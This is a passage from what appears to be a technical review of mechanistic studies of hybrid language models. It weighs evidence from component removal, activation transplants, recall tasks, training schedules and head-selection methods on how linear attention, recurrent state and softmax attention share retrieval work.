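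The gap may also overstate how much information the linear attention retains. In the inference-time hybrid, about three quarters of the gap comes from HellaSwag, where the model scores 70.6 with both parts and 51.2 with the window alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues restricted the base version of the same Mistral model to a window that kept the opening tokens, and its HellaSwag score fell only from 81.2 to 80.6. Much of the linear attention's contribution might therefore come from replacing four attention sinks. On WinoGrande, whose questions are a sentence or two long, the inference-time hybrid scored the same with and without linear attention.

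### Removing parts of hybrids trained from scratch

A model trained with both components from the start may use them differently. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two small hybrids of this kind in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, skipping the 18 linear-attention layers reduced the MMLU score from 48.9% to 25.0%, and skipping the six softmax layers reduced it to 21.4%. Both scores are close to guessing, and mathematics scores fell to zero in each case. Borobia et al. conclude that the model uses both components.

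But a control experiment weakens the accuracy results as evidence about either component, because skipping the same number of layers at random also reduced the model to guessing. Skipping 18 random layers gave an average of 0.199 over five benchmarks, against 0.202 for skipping the 18 linear-attention layers. Skipping six random layers gave 0.206, against 0.210 for skipping the softmax layers.

Perplexity seems to separate the components better. It rose about 35,200-fold without linear attention and 82-fold without softmax attention. But part of this difference may come from the network's first layer, which is a linear-attention layer and is therefore always skipped when all the linear attention is. In five trials that each skipped six random layers, perplexity reached 204,370 in the one trial that skipped the first layer and averaged 350 in the other four.

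When Michalak and Abreu removed only attention from two sizes of RecurrentGemma and from Jamba, accuracy at finding a sentence in a long text fell to 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt didn't help. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. The researchers concluded that the SSM layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment, because a model can fail without one component even when the others contribute. One of the paper's own results is also evidence against it. When attention in RecurrentGemma-2B was switched off only while the model read the prompt, and restored for writing the answer, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 68.8%. The recurrent layers and MLPs must have produced the entries that attention looked up in this run.

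Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, removed stored information and left the layers in place. The model first read a context, such as a dictionary or an instruction. The researchers then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state and let the model read the question normally. Scores for Qwen3.5-4B run from 0 to 1:

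| Task | Both kept | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the requested language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Keep up a persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

They also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Qwen3.5-4B always gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language requested by the second. This is better evidence than deletion, because both memories came from real contexts. The division is less clean in some other models. In Falcon-H1-34B, for example, persona survived better in the attention cache than in the recurrent state.

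A software fault can produce the same zeros. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public implementations ignore a restored recurrent state if the question arrives as several tokens at once. The program reports no error, and the recurrent state looks empty. For each model, they confirmed that the restored state changed the output.

The division is less absolute for questions about ordinary documents. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) let information pass from the context to the question through only one of the two routes. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both routes, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with the recurrent state alone. The two single-route scores add up to 25.3%, so at least 4.9% of the questions needed both routes. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attention-only score to 25.0% but barely changed the recurrent-only score,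 at 5.0%. This resembles the imbalance in converted models, and Lee and colleagues use a similar remedy, extra training in which attention can't reach the earlier context.

### How linear attention builds the query

These results suggest that attention does the retrieval and the recurrent layers have other functions. Zeng and colleagues found that one of these is determining what attention retrieves.

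They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the model off after successive layers, it chose among the eight values no better than chance until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), a softmax layer. They call this layer the reader because it looks up the entry. They then tested the blocks of three linear-attention layers between softmax layers.

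To remove a block, they set the output of its linear attention to zero at every token but kept its MLPs. To transplant one, they used two prompts with the same dictionary and different questions, say about banana and ginger. They copied the block's output at the final token from the banana run into the ginger run and checked whether the model now gave banana's value. Two blocks stood out:

| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
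|---|---|---|---|
| Encode (layers 0 to 2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16 to 18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

In the intact model, accuracy is 1.00 and the reader puts 0.83 of its attention on the right entry.

The Encode block preserves each token's identity in a form that later layers can use. Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a simple linear function applied to each token separately, and recall stayed perfect. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block also helps predict ordinary text in other ways. Transplanting its output between prompts probably has no effect because both prompts end with the same token, so the transplanted output is almost the same as the one it replaces.

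The Address block determines which entry the reader looks for. The researchers recomputed the reader's query vector without the block and, in a separate test, did the same for the entries' key vectors. The reader picked the right entry on only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but on all of them with the altered keys.

They also found that the block builds its query using the name of the queried key, which is already in its recurrent state before the final token. Copying the recurrent state from just before the final token redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at the final token redirected none.

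This is consistent with Afendulev and colleagues' finding of zero recall from the recurrent state. They deleted the recurrent state built up while the model read the dictionary, but then let the model read the question normally. The recurrent layers could still store "mango" from the question and pass it to attention, which had the dictionary in its cache. The recurrent state could therefore control the lookup without holding a usable copy of the dictionary.

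### Why the answer survives removal

Removing the Address block leaves the reader almost unable to find the right dictionary entry, yet accuracy remains perfect. Softmax layers 23 and 27 also read the dictionary, and the linear-attention blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal about which entry to find. Normally the Address block's signal dominates and determines which entry all the readers retrieve. When the block is removed, the weaker signal is enough for the later readers to find the right entry.

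Researchers often call this kind of compensation self-repair, which is slightly misleading here because the backup signal was already present and removal only exposed it.

The damage does lower the logit difference between the right value and one alternative, from 23.8 to 11.6. But the right value is still about 100,000 times as probable as the alternative, so accuracy doesn't change. The backup is also less reliable with other wording. When the dictionary stated each value before its key, accuracy without the Address block fell to 0.76.

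Redundancy also explains why transplanting a single layer has little effect. Suppose each of the three layers in the Address block adds equal support for the key in the question. If a researcher replaces one layer's output, two layers still support ginger and one supports banana, so the model answers for ginger until all three are replaced. The actual layers may not contribute equally, but the results fit this explanation. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting the most effective single layer moved 0.10 of the reader's attention to the other entry and changed no answers, while transplanting the whole block moved 0.78.

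A researcher who tested only single layers would have concluded that linear attention doesn't direct retrieval. The number of layers that must be transplanted together also varies between models. In Granite 4.0's 1-billion-parameter hybrid, transplanting one layer redirected 93% of answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, transplanting one whole block redirected the first of two readers but changed at most 6% of answers, because the other reader still followed the original question. Transplanting both Address blocks changed 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the wording.

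### Moving a block between Qwen and Granite

Different companies trained Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. If their Address blocks do the same job, a block from one model might work inside the other.

Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors and left all the weights unchanged. They removed the receiving model's Address block, or both blocks in the larger Granite model, and inserted the donor's. Because a linear map alone might produce the result, they also tried replacing the block with only a map, and inserting the donor's block with its linear attention set to zero.

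| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map alone | Donor block, linear attention zeroed | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B into Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B into Qwen 0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 9B into Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B into Qwen 9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the blocks do interchangeable work on this task. The controls rule out the objection that a flexible map could make any two components look alike, because the maps fail without the donor's recurrent computation. However, two blocks can still compute the same query by different internal steps.

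The last row is weaker. The researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19 so that later readers couldn't compensate, which lowered its intact accuracy to 0.75. Granite's two Address blocks may have restored so little because the experiment ran them without the softmax layer that normally sits between them.

### Larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests on six Qwen3.5 models, averaging over three ways of wording the prompt:

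| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides all the main readers, partly because the first reader passes the target on to the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader doesn't pass the target on, and different blocks guide different readers. No single block can redirect the answer in these two models, so the researchers removed or transplanted all the Address blocks together.

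The transplants show that linear attention directs retrieval in both the smallest model and the 27-billion-parameter model, although removal alone would suggest that it does so only in the smallest. Size doesn't fully explain the redundancy, since the 35B-A3B model depends heavily on its Address blocks. That model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but one such model isn't enough to establish whether the design causes this dependence.

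### Questions that take two steps

In the dictionary task, the question includes the key. Kale and colleagues studied questions where the model has to infer the key, such as "Where is the ball?" when the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. Their crossed test shows whether the vector at each depth carries the name, the position of the fact or the answer.

In all twelve models tested, the effect of the name peaked just before one layer, then fell across that layer while the effect of the finished answer rose. In hybrids that alternate layer types, attention layers did most of this conversion from name to answer. Only four of Nemotron-H's 52 layers are attention layers, but they account for 95% of the conversion.

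To find out what carries the owner's name to the attention layer, the researchers ran each model on two stories that differed only in whether Alice or Bob owned the ball. They copied the outputs of selected recurrent layers from the Bob run into the Alice run, then tested the resulting vector in a new story. In all four hybrids, the vector partly looked up Bob's location and looked up Alice's less strongly than before.

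As a control, the researchers also copied the outputs of recurrent layers that had seemed to contribute almost nothing. In Nemotron-H, this created nearly as much of the Bob lookup as copying the selected layers' outputs did, but it left the Alice lookup almost intact. The loss of the Alice lookup is therefore better evidence than the appearance of the Bob lookup that the selected layers normally carry the name.

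The recurrent layers can sometimes retrieve facts too. Kale and colleagues tested this in seven hybrids, in which two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. They replaced the states of those layers with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, so that Alice was in the kitchen. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 on average, and the odds shifted in the expected direction in all 200 stories. Swapping two places that were irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

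Four of the seven hybrids showed this effect, and their architecture doesn't explain which ones did. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, but the 9B model showed the effect and the 12B model didn't. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the answers were numbers instead of places.

This qualifies the claim that SSM layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but it doesn't refute the zeros in the deletion experiments. A factor of 2.7 is about one logit, and attention had already put its answer several logits ahead, so a contribution of that size didn't change the top answer and can't be measured by accuracy. When the researchers skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the exchanged memory changed Nemotron-H's top answer in a further 22% of stories.

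### What each method establishes

Removing a component tests whether the model needs it. If performance collapses, the rest of the model, as it stands, can't do the task without the component, though the component's role may be very general, as the Encode block's is. If performance holds up, either the component does nothing or something else can replace it. Judged by accuracy after removal, the linear attention in converted Mistral and the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B both look useless, but only the linear attention adds almost nothing, while the Address block selects the answer.

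Removing a component also may not remove the information it carries. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied a common version of this test, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some fact from a model's vectors and then delete the direction the classifier relies on. A new classifier trained after the deletion could read the fact as well as before. Suppose a vector stores the same number twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy breaks a model that reads that copy but not one that reads the second, though both need y. Jiang therefore deleted directions until no linear classifier could recover the fact. Accuracy then dropped by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, compared with less than 3% when he deleted the same number of random directions.

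Transplantation tests whether a component's output is sufficient to determine the answer, given everything else in the receiving run. If the answer follows the transplanted output, it is. The test can detect only what differs between the two runs, so it misses components like the Encode block that do the same thing in both. It can also miss a component that shares its function with others. A successful transplant doesn't show that the model would fail without the component.

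An engineer who wants to delete a block from a finished model needs the removal test, run on varied prompts and measuring logit gaps as well as accuracy. Someone who wants to explain how the intact model chooses its answer learns more from the transplant test. Neither test predicts how a model would perform if it were trained without the component. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B scores at chance on MMLU when its softmax layers are removed, but Llamba-8B, which has no softmax attention, scores about 60% in the comparison by Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues.

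## What internal measurements can say about a model that fails

If a model rarely gives the right answer on the original text, corrupting the text barely lowers its accuracy, so there is little accuracy to restore. This is a problem for Aryaman Arora and colleagues' argument, because they want to use internal measurements to explain why some architectures fail at recall as well as why others succeed.

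### Dividing by a small gap

The denominator of the attribution score is the gap between the original and corrupted likelihoods. The table shows this gap at width 256 for the three architectures that did worst, with Attention for comparison. The last column shows how much the score changes if the restored likelihood changes by one percentage point.

| Architecture | Original | Corrupted | Gap in points | Change in score |
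|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 95.2 | 0.01 |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 28.4 | 0.04 |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |

For H3 and BaseConv, a change of one percentage point in average likelihood shifts the score by more than the whole range from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery). The real fluctuations may be smaller, since all three runs use the same texts. But there are only 320 texts, so if the likelihood on one of them went from 0 to 1, the average would rise by 0.31 points and H3's score by 0.78. BaseConv's likelihood barely falls after the corruption, which suggests that it is mostly guessing.

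Version 2 of the recall study dealt with this by dropping every run with a gap of 0.01 (one percentage point) or less. Neither H3 nor BaseConv in the table would pass. The filter is sensible but lenient, because a one-point fluctuation can still move the score of a run that barely passes from 0 to 1. Version 2 took the only BaseConv run that passed as a sign of induction, and described the best H3 runs as using direct retrieval. Version 3 gives the safer description that both architectures failed to learn the task.

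The filter also limits the results on mechanisms to models that had learned at least part of the task. Hyena is the most useful of the weak models because its gap is large enough to measure. Restoring the query brings back most of what Hyena can do, so when it succeeds, its first layer has usually delivered the answer. The accuracy of a one-layer Hyena is consistent with this, at 31.56% against 29.69% for two layers. But a score of 1 would mean only that the likelihood had returned to 29.9%, and would not explain why the other 70% is missing.

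### Three reasons for failure

A model may fail at recall because its architecture can't express a solution with any weights. Its state may be too small for the number of pairs. Or a solution may exist and fit in the state, but training didn't find it. Any of these can leave a model with the same low accuracy and a gap close to zero, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
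|---|---|---|
| The architecture can't express a solution | A proof | A construction, or one trained model that succeeds |
| The state is too small | A counting argument, or failures that begin as pairs are added and go away as the state grows | Success with as many pairs and the same state |
| Training missed the solution | Success after changing only the learning rate, the starting weights or the order of the examples | A proof that no solution exists |

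One successful training run shows that an architecture can do a task, but no number of failed runs can prove that it can't, because another way of training it might work.

These causes are easy to confuse, as when two-layer Attention collapses on recall without position embeddings. The obvious explanation is that the architecture can no longer express induction, because the first layer treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection. At the 3 in A 2 C 3, it can't tell whether A or C came just before.

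However, two layers can solve the task indirectly without position embeddings. Suppose the first layer averages all the tokens up to each position in A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1. C makes up none of the average at the 2, a quarter at the 3, a sixth at the 9 and an eighth at the 1. If the second layer attends only to values and picks the one with the largest share of C, it finds the 3. With 32 pairs, the shares at the last two values differ by only 1/62 − 1/64, or about 0.0005. The model would need very precise vectors to use such a small difference, and training would probably not find this solution. So the drop to 5.62% shows that Attention needs position embeddings in practice, but it doesn't prove that two layers need them in principle.

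*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a more direct construction, with weights that produce an induction head in a three-layer Transformer without position encoding. Recurrent models depend much less on position embeddings than Transformers do. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested Mamba with no position embeddings and with three different kinds, and it scored 99% every time, while Hyena stayed between 29% and 33%.

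H3's 1.0% on ordinary recall is weak evidence about what the architecture can express. Fu and colleagues' single-layer solution for H3 needs a separate channel for each key, and a model of width 256 doesn't have enough channels for several thousand keys, but a more compact solution may exist. H3 also did better on Associative Treecall, where it beat Mamba at three of the five widths when Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested it on question-and-answer pairs they had kept out of training.

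### When the state is too small

The counting bound proves that a state of fixed size must eventually run out of room. To find out whether a particular model has reached that point, a researcher can add pairs until it fails and then check whether a larger state helps. In Boesch and Wee's one-layer experiments, Gated DeltaNet without a convolution scored 100% with 8 pairs, 97% with 16 and about 52% with 32. Their tuning showed that a poor learning rate caused much of the drop at 32 pairs, although a gradual decline is also what one would expect from a memory filling up.

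Width is also a less direct test than it seems, because it changes more than the size of the state. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared models on the copying task that Jelassi and colleagues had used:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
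| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Comparing only the two models with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 would have made Mamba look incapable of copying. The wide Mamba solves the task, but a larger total memory can't be the reason. A Mamba layer's state normally grows in proportion to its width, so the 24-layer model has about 45% more total state than the wide one. The wide model may succeed because each layer has more state, or simply because it is easier to train.

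In other cases, the state does seem to be the limit. *Latest Exact Match Attention* tested Gated DeltaNet on recall with up to 4,096 pairs. Neither lowering the peak learning rate to 0.0003 nor raising it to 0.003 improved its recall over long distances. According to the paper, a larger state should raise the number of pairs the model can learn. That is plausible, but trying two other learning rates is not enough to rule out a training problem.

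*Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) estimates how much of its state a recurrent model uses and compares this with the size available. In state saturation, a failing model uses nearly all of its state, so it needs a larger one. In state collapse, it leaves much of its state unused, so it might improve at the same size. Gated linear attention collapsed on tasks with many pairs, while plain linear attention used more of its state. Unlike restored likelihood, this measurement works even when the model gets no answers right, but it doesn't show why training led a model to leave its state unused.

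### Learning rates

Okpekpe and Orvieto make the strongest case that researchers have mistaken training failures for limits of the architecture. They trained one-layer and two-layer models, with widths from 64 to 2,048, to recall pairs from texts ranging from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs. They ran a separate learning-rate sweep and three random seeds for each configuration, using about 20,000 GPU-hours in total. Mamba could do the task on texts much longer than its width, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. A one-layer Mamba of width 64 learned to recall 16 pairs from a text of 256 tokens, while Hyena needed a width of 1,024.

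This raises a doubt about the failures in the recall study. The roughly 200 runs per experiment in version 2 leave only six or seven learning rates for each architecture and width, across a thousandfold range, so the sweep could have missed a narrow range of learning rates that work. Hyena's width of 256 was about four times its text length of 66 tokens, the ratio at which it succeeded for Okpekpe and Orvieto. Their models also answered many queries per text and went through the data 50 times, compared with one query and 16 passes in the recall study. More training might well have raised Hyena's score, although the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

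Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Transformers and SSMs differ mainly in how easily they train rather than in what they can express. This is too strong as a general claim, because the counting bound holds at any learning rate. It is more convincing for short recall tasks, where the state has more than enough capacity.

They suspect that Mamba is sensitive because its state fades. If a state keeps 90% of its content at each step, only about 0.1% of a token's contribution is left after 64 steps. The training signal that would teach the model to store that token shrinks in the same way. DeltaNet's update doesn't require this fading, which may be why DeltaNet is less sensitive. However, Boesch and Wee compared DeltaNet with and without a fading state over 20 seeds and found no significant difference in recall, so fading may matter less in some designs.

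### Starting weights

*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence about fading. The researchers first looked inside models that had failed to copy 50-character strings and found that the Mamba layers drew mostly on recent tokens. When they replaced one of the eight layers with softmax attention, the model copied perfectly, and the attention layer attended to the right place in the original string.

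They then chose starting weights to make a Mamba layer behave more like that attention layer. In the SSM update hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, they set A close to 1 so that the state hardly fades at the start of training. They also made the weights that produce B and C similar. B determines how the layer stores a token, and C determines how it reads the state, so the layer starts out retrieving tokens that resemble the current one. For Mamba-2, they also initialized the short convolution to pass each token through unchanged.

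With these starting weights, a Mamba-2 with a state size of 32 copied about as well as an ordinary one with a state size of 512. A two-layer Mamba-2 of width 1,024 with these weights learned the recall task on texts of 1,800 tokens or more, while the ordinary version failed at around 900. Trockman and colleagues kept the architecture and state size the same in both recall models, so the ordinary model's failures at those lengths came from training. However, they tried only three learning rates, and a finer sweep might have narrowed the gap.

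This experiment also shows that enlarging the state can fail to reveal a memory limit. With ordinary starting weights, a larger state hardly increased the length of string that Mamba-2 could copy beyond its training length, because the model hadn't learned to use the extra memory. A larger state did help when the model started from the new weights.

### The interference wall

Boesch and Wee found a failure that looked even more like a limit of the architecture. They placed four key-value pairs at the start of a text, followed by distracting tokens and a query. The two-layer models had to give one answer at the end, and guessing would be right about 1.9% of the time. Attention scored 100%, but Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in every run, at lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens.

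Boesch and Wee called the failure an interference wall. They proposed that the distractors overwrite the pairs, and that a single answer at the end gives the model too little signal to learn what to ignore. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution can store 32 pairs almost perfectly when there are no distractors, so four pairs shouldn't exceed its capacity. Fading memory doesn't fit well either, because recall should then get worse with distance, and these models were already at chance at the shortest length.

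They tested this by changing how far apart the pairs and the query were during training, a form of curriculum. The architecture stayed the same, and the test always used the full distance. In one pair of runs, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%. Repeated runs of Gated DeltaNet with a convolution gave these results, counting a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 80%:

| Text length | Distance during training | Successful runs |
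|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | Always the full distance | 1 of 10 |
| 64 tokens | Random | 7 of 10 |
| 256 tokens | Random | 0 of 9 |
| 256 tokens | Increases on a fixed schedule | 4 of 5 |
| 512 tokens | Increases on a fixed schedule | 0 of 6 |
| 512 tokens | Increases only while accuracy holds up | 6 of 6 |

The runs in the first row had several questions per text, so a stronger training signal alone was rarely enough. In the longer texts, the distractors also reused the real keys, which made the task harder. At each length, the architecture looked incapable of the task until it was trained with a different method.

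Transformers can have the same problem. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained them to continue number sequences that followed different rules. When training included all the rules from the start, the models learned at most four, even with six layers or a width of 4,096. They learned more when the rules were added gradually.

### What failed models have stored

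Most of what we know about why these models fail comes from retraining them. In the recall study, the researchers retrained models to test the effects of convolutions, position embeddings and depth, and judged success by accuracy. Measuring restored likelihood also showed the route that information takes in models that succeed at least some of the time. This measurement can suggest which component to change, but it did not for H3 and BaseConv on ordinary recall.

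Internal evidence can still be useful before retraining. Trockman and colleagues got the idea for their starting weights by comparing the layers of failed and successful models, and retraining then showed that the idea worked.

Researchers can also examine a failed model's memory directly. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) does this for mLSTM, a recurrent design that stores associations in a matrix. The models had one block and about 78,000 parameters, and the task was recall with 80% distracting tokens. Each run stayed at about 3% accuracy for hundreds or thousands of steps, then either jumped above 90% or ran out of training time.

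An earlier study reported that a different way of reading the matrix improved recall. In the replication, it raised successful runs from 3 of 16 to 9 of 16. But the ordinary design succeeded in 11 of 16 runs after the same number of steps when the learning rate fell more slowly. On a benchmark with a fixed training budget, an architecture could therefore appear to have better memory when it had only learned sooner. Aquino-Michaels also trained models with the new way of reading and gradually removed it towards the end of training. In 12 of 16 runs, the resulting ordinary mLSTM had at least 95% accuracy, which proves that the ordinary design can express the solution.

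For each trained model, Aquino-Michaels then fitted a linear decoder that tried to recover the right value from the matrix, using the model's own stored key. As a control, the decoder also tried with the key of another pair from the same text:

| Models | Accuracy on the task | Decoded with the right key | Decoded with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, ordinary read | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
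| Failed, new read | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| Successful, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| Successful, new read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The failed models had stored about half the associations in a form that a simple decoder could recover, but they had not learned to retrieve them. This explains part of the failure, which neither accuracy nor restored likelihood could have done. Patching detects only information that affects the model's output, whereas a decoder can also find information that the model doesn't use. Adding the new way of reading to 12 failed models without further training left all of them at chance, so the result doesn't mean that a quick repair would work.

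The same method could test Boesch and Wee's explanation of the interference wall. They inferred from accuracy that distractors overwrite the pairs, but the models might have kept many of the pairs but failed to read them, as the mLSTM models did. If a decoder could recover the four pairs from the state just before the query, overwriting would not be the main problem.

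## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts or improves anything

Aryaman Arora and colleagues recommend internal measurement as a tool for designing architectures as well as understanding them. To be useful for design, it has to do something that benchmark scores can't do as easily, such as predict how a model will behave on untested inputs or point engineers to a change that would improve it. There is some evidence of both, but most of it lacks a comparison with what could be done using good benchmark scores.

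### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Transformers to read a list of shuffles of three or five objects and output the order of the objects after each shuffle. For example, swapping the first two of A B C gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A.

Each model learned one of two procedures. In the associative procedure, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the list. The first layer works out the joint effect of two adjacent shuffles, the second combines four, and the third combines eight, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. In the parity procedure, the model first works out whether the shuffles add up to an even or odd number of swaps, which it can do by counting the shuffles that amount to an odd number. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then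 works out which of the remaining orders is correct, layer by layer.

Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the procedures by patching and by training simple classifiers on the models' vectors. To patch, they corrupted the first shuffle and restored the vectors of the first few tokens at one layer. In some models, restoring certain stretches recovered part of the answer but not its parity, as expected from the parity procedure. They caution that a model using either procedure must show the matching pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove the model uses that procedure.

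Both the associative and the parity models were accurate up to about the training length of 100 shuffles and then failed abruptly, but the associative models tended to stay accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. In a small side experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on gradually longer sequences. All five were perfect at 25 shuffles, but only the two associative models, and none of the three parity models, remained accurate when the length rose to 50.

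Here the mechanism seems to predict a later score, but scores could have predicted it too. A parity model first learns to get the parity right over the whole sequence and only then learns the exact orders, while an associative model improves at both together. In their later experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas therefore sorted models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without examining their internals. So someone can identify the procedure early from scores if they know to score parity separately. Because the labels in those experiments came from accuracy, they are also partly a measure of how well the models generalised.

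Knowing about the two procedures helped the researchers control which one a model learned. Models trained first on parity alone then learned the parity procedure. Models that started from scratch by learning to predict documents with a simple topic structure always learned the associative one. Without such preparation, GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures. Pythia models mostly learned the associative procedure if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity procedure if they hadn't. All of these are Transformers, so a researcher who examined only one trained model could easily mistake its procedure for a property of the architecture.

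### Held-out pairs in Associative Treecall

Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested whether induction generalises better than direct retrieval. They used Associative Treecall with 20 terminals and rules of up to five symbols, and kept a fifth of the possible query-answer pairs out of training. A model that had memorised common pairings should do badly on the new pairs, while one that finds the answer in the text should do about as well on them as on the pairs it saw in training.

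Every architecture did much worse on the new pairs. Attention at width 256 scored 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on new ones. The paper gives Mamba's best accuracy on familiar pairs as 65.00%, but this is probably its accuracy on new pairs. Mamba had matched or beaten Attention on this grammar before the split, and the paper describes Mamba's accuracy on familiar pairs as unusually high compared with its accuracy on new ones. If 65.00% is Mamba's accuracy on new pairs, it got about ten fewer of the 320 new questions right than Attention did, so the two generalised about equally well.

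The researchers concluded that induction is not more general than direct retrieval. Version 3 keeps this experiment in an appendix that still uses the older label for Mamba, although the main text now says that Mamba performs induction. If both models perform induction, comparing them can't show whether direct retrieval generalises as well as induction does.

The weaker models are more informative. Relative to its accuracy on familiar pairs, H3, which the researchers labelled as using direct retrieval, generalised nearly as well as Attention. BaseConv, which they labelled as using induction, hardly generalised at all. H3's label could be wrong for the same reason as Mamba's, since its first SSM can also bring neighbouring tokens together. BaseConv is a clearer case because it showed the sign of induction on familiar pairs but much less of it on new ones. Anyone who predicted good generalisation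 from its mechanism on familiar pairs would have been wrong.

### Keeping ten attention heads

Engineers who convert a Transformer into a hybrid have to decide which parts of its attention to keep. Bick and colleagues had already found that restoring a single attention layer could raise a converted model's MMLU score. In 2026 they developed a method for choosing what to keep, called retrieval-aware distillation. As in their earlier study, they ranked attention heads by how much dictionary recall depended on each one. They kept only the highest-ranked of Llama-3.2-1B's 512 heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model on 12 billion tokens.

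Their main measure is coverage, the hybrid's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests as a share of the original model's. Coverage was 49.2% with no attention heads and 95.0% with ten. One of the five tests, dictionary recall, inflates the gain because the researchers also used it to choose the heads. On the other four tests, coverage rose from 65.5% to 92.7%, still a large gain from keeping 2% of the heads.

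Most hybrids keep whole attention layers at regular intervals, so Bick and colleagues compared their method with that. The model has 16 layers (numbered from 0) with 32 heads each:

| Attention kept | Heads kept | Top ten heads included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 2, 6, 10, 14 | 128 | 2 | 98.3% |
| Layers 0, 5, 10, 15 | 128 | 4 | 97.8% |
| Layers 0, 4, 8, 12 | 128 | 5 | 96.3% |
| Layers 3, 7, 11, 15 | 128 | 1 | 92.9% |
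| Layers 1, 5, 9, 13 | 128 | 2 | 89.3% |
| The top ten heads only | 10 | 10 | 95.0% |

If the ranking identified the heads that a hybrid needs, layouts with more of the high-ranked heads should do better, but the results are mixed. Bick and colleagues point out that the best layout with three attention layers includes layers 4 and 9, which contain the two highest-ranked heads. However, the best layout in the table contains neither of those heads, and the worst contains the top one. Some of this may be noise, because there is only one result per layout. The ranking also shows which heads the original Transformer relies on, and a hybrid may learn during training to retrieve with other heads.

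The comparison has no control with ten randomly chosen heads, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the ranking and how much from keeping any ten heads in several layers.

The memory saving is also smaller than it appears. Bick and colleagues calculate that their hybrid needs 11.0 MB for a text of 4,096 tokens, against 35.8 MB for a hybrid with four full attention layers. The 11.0 MB figure assumes ten heads and a recurrent state an eighth of the usual size. The model that reached 95.0% coverage had the full-size state, and the closest model they tested with the small state had 20 heads and reached 90.0%. With the full-size state, their formula gives about 14 MB at 4,096 tokens and no saving at 128 tokens.

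### Choosing layers by loss

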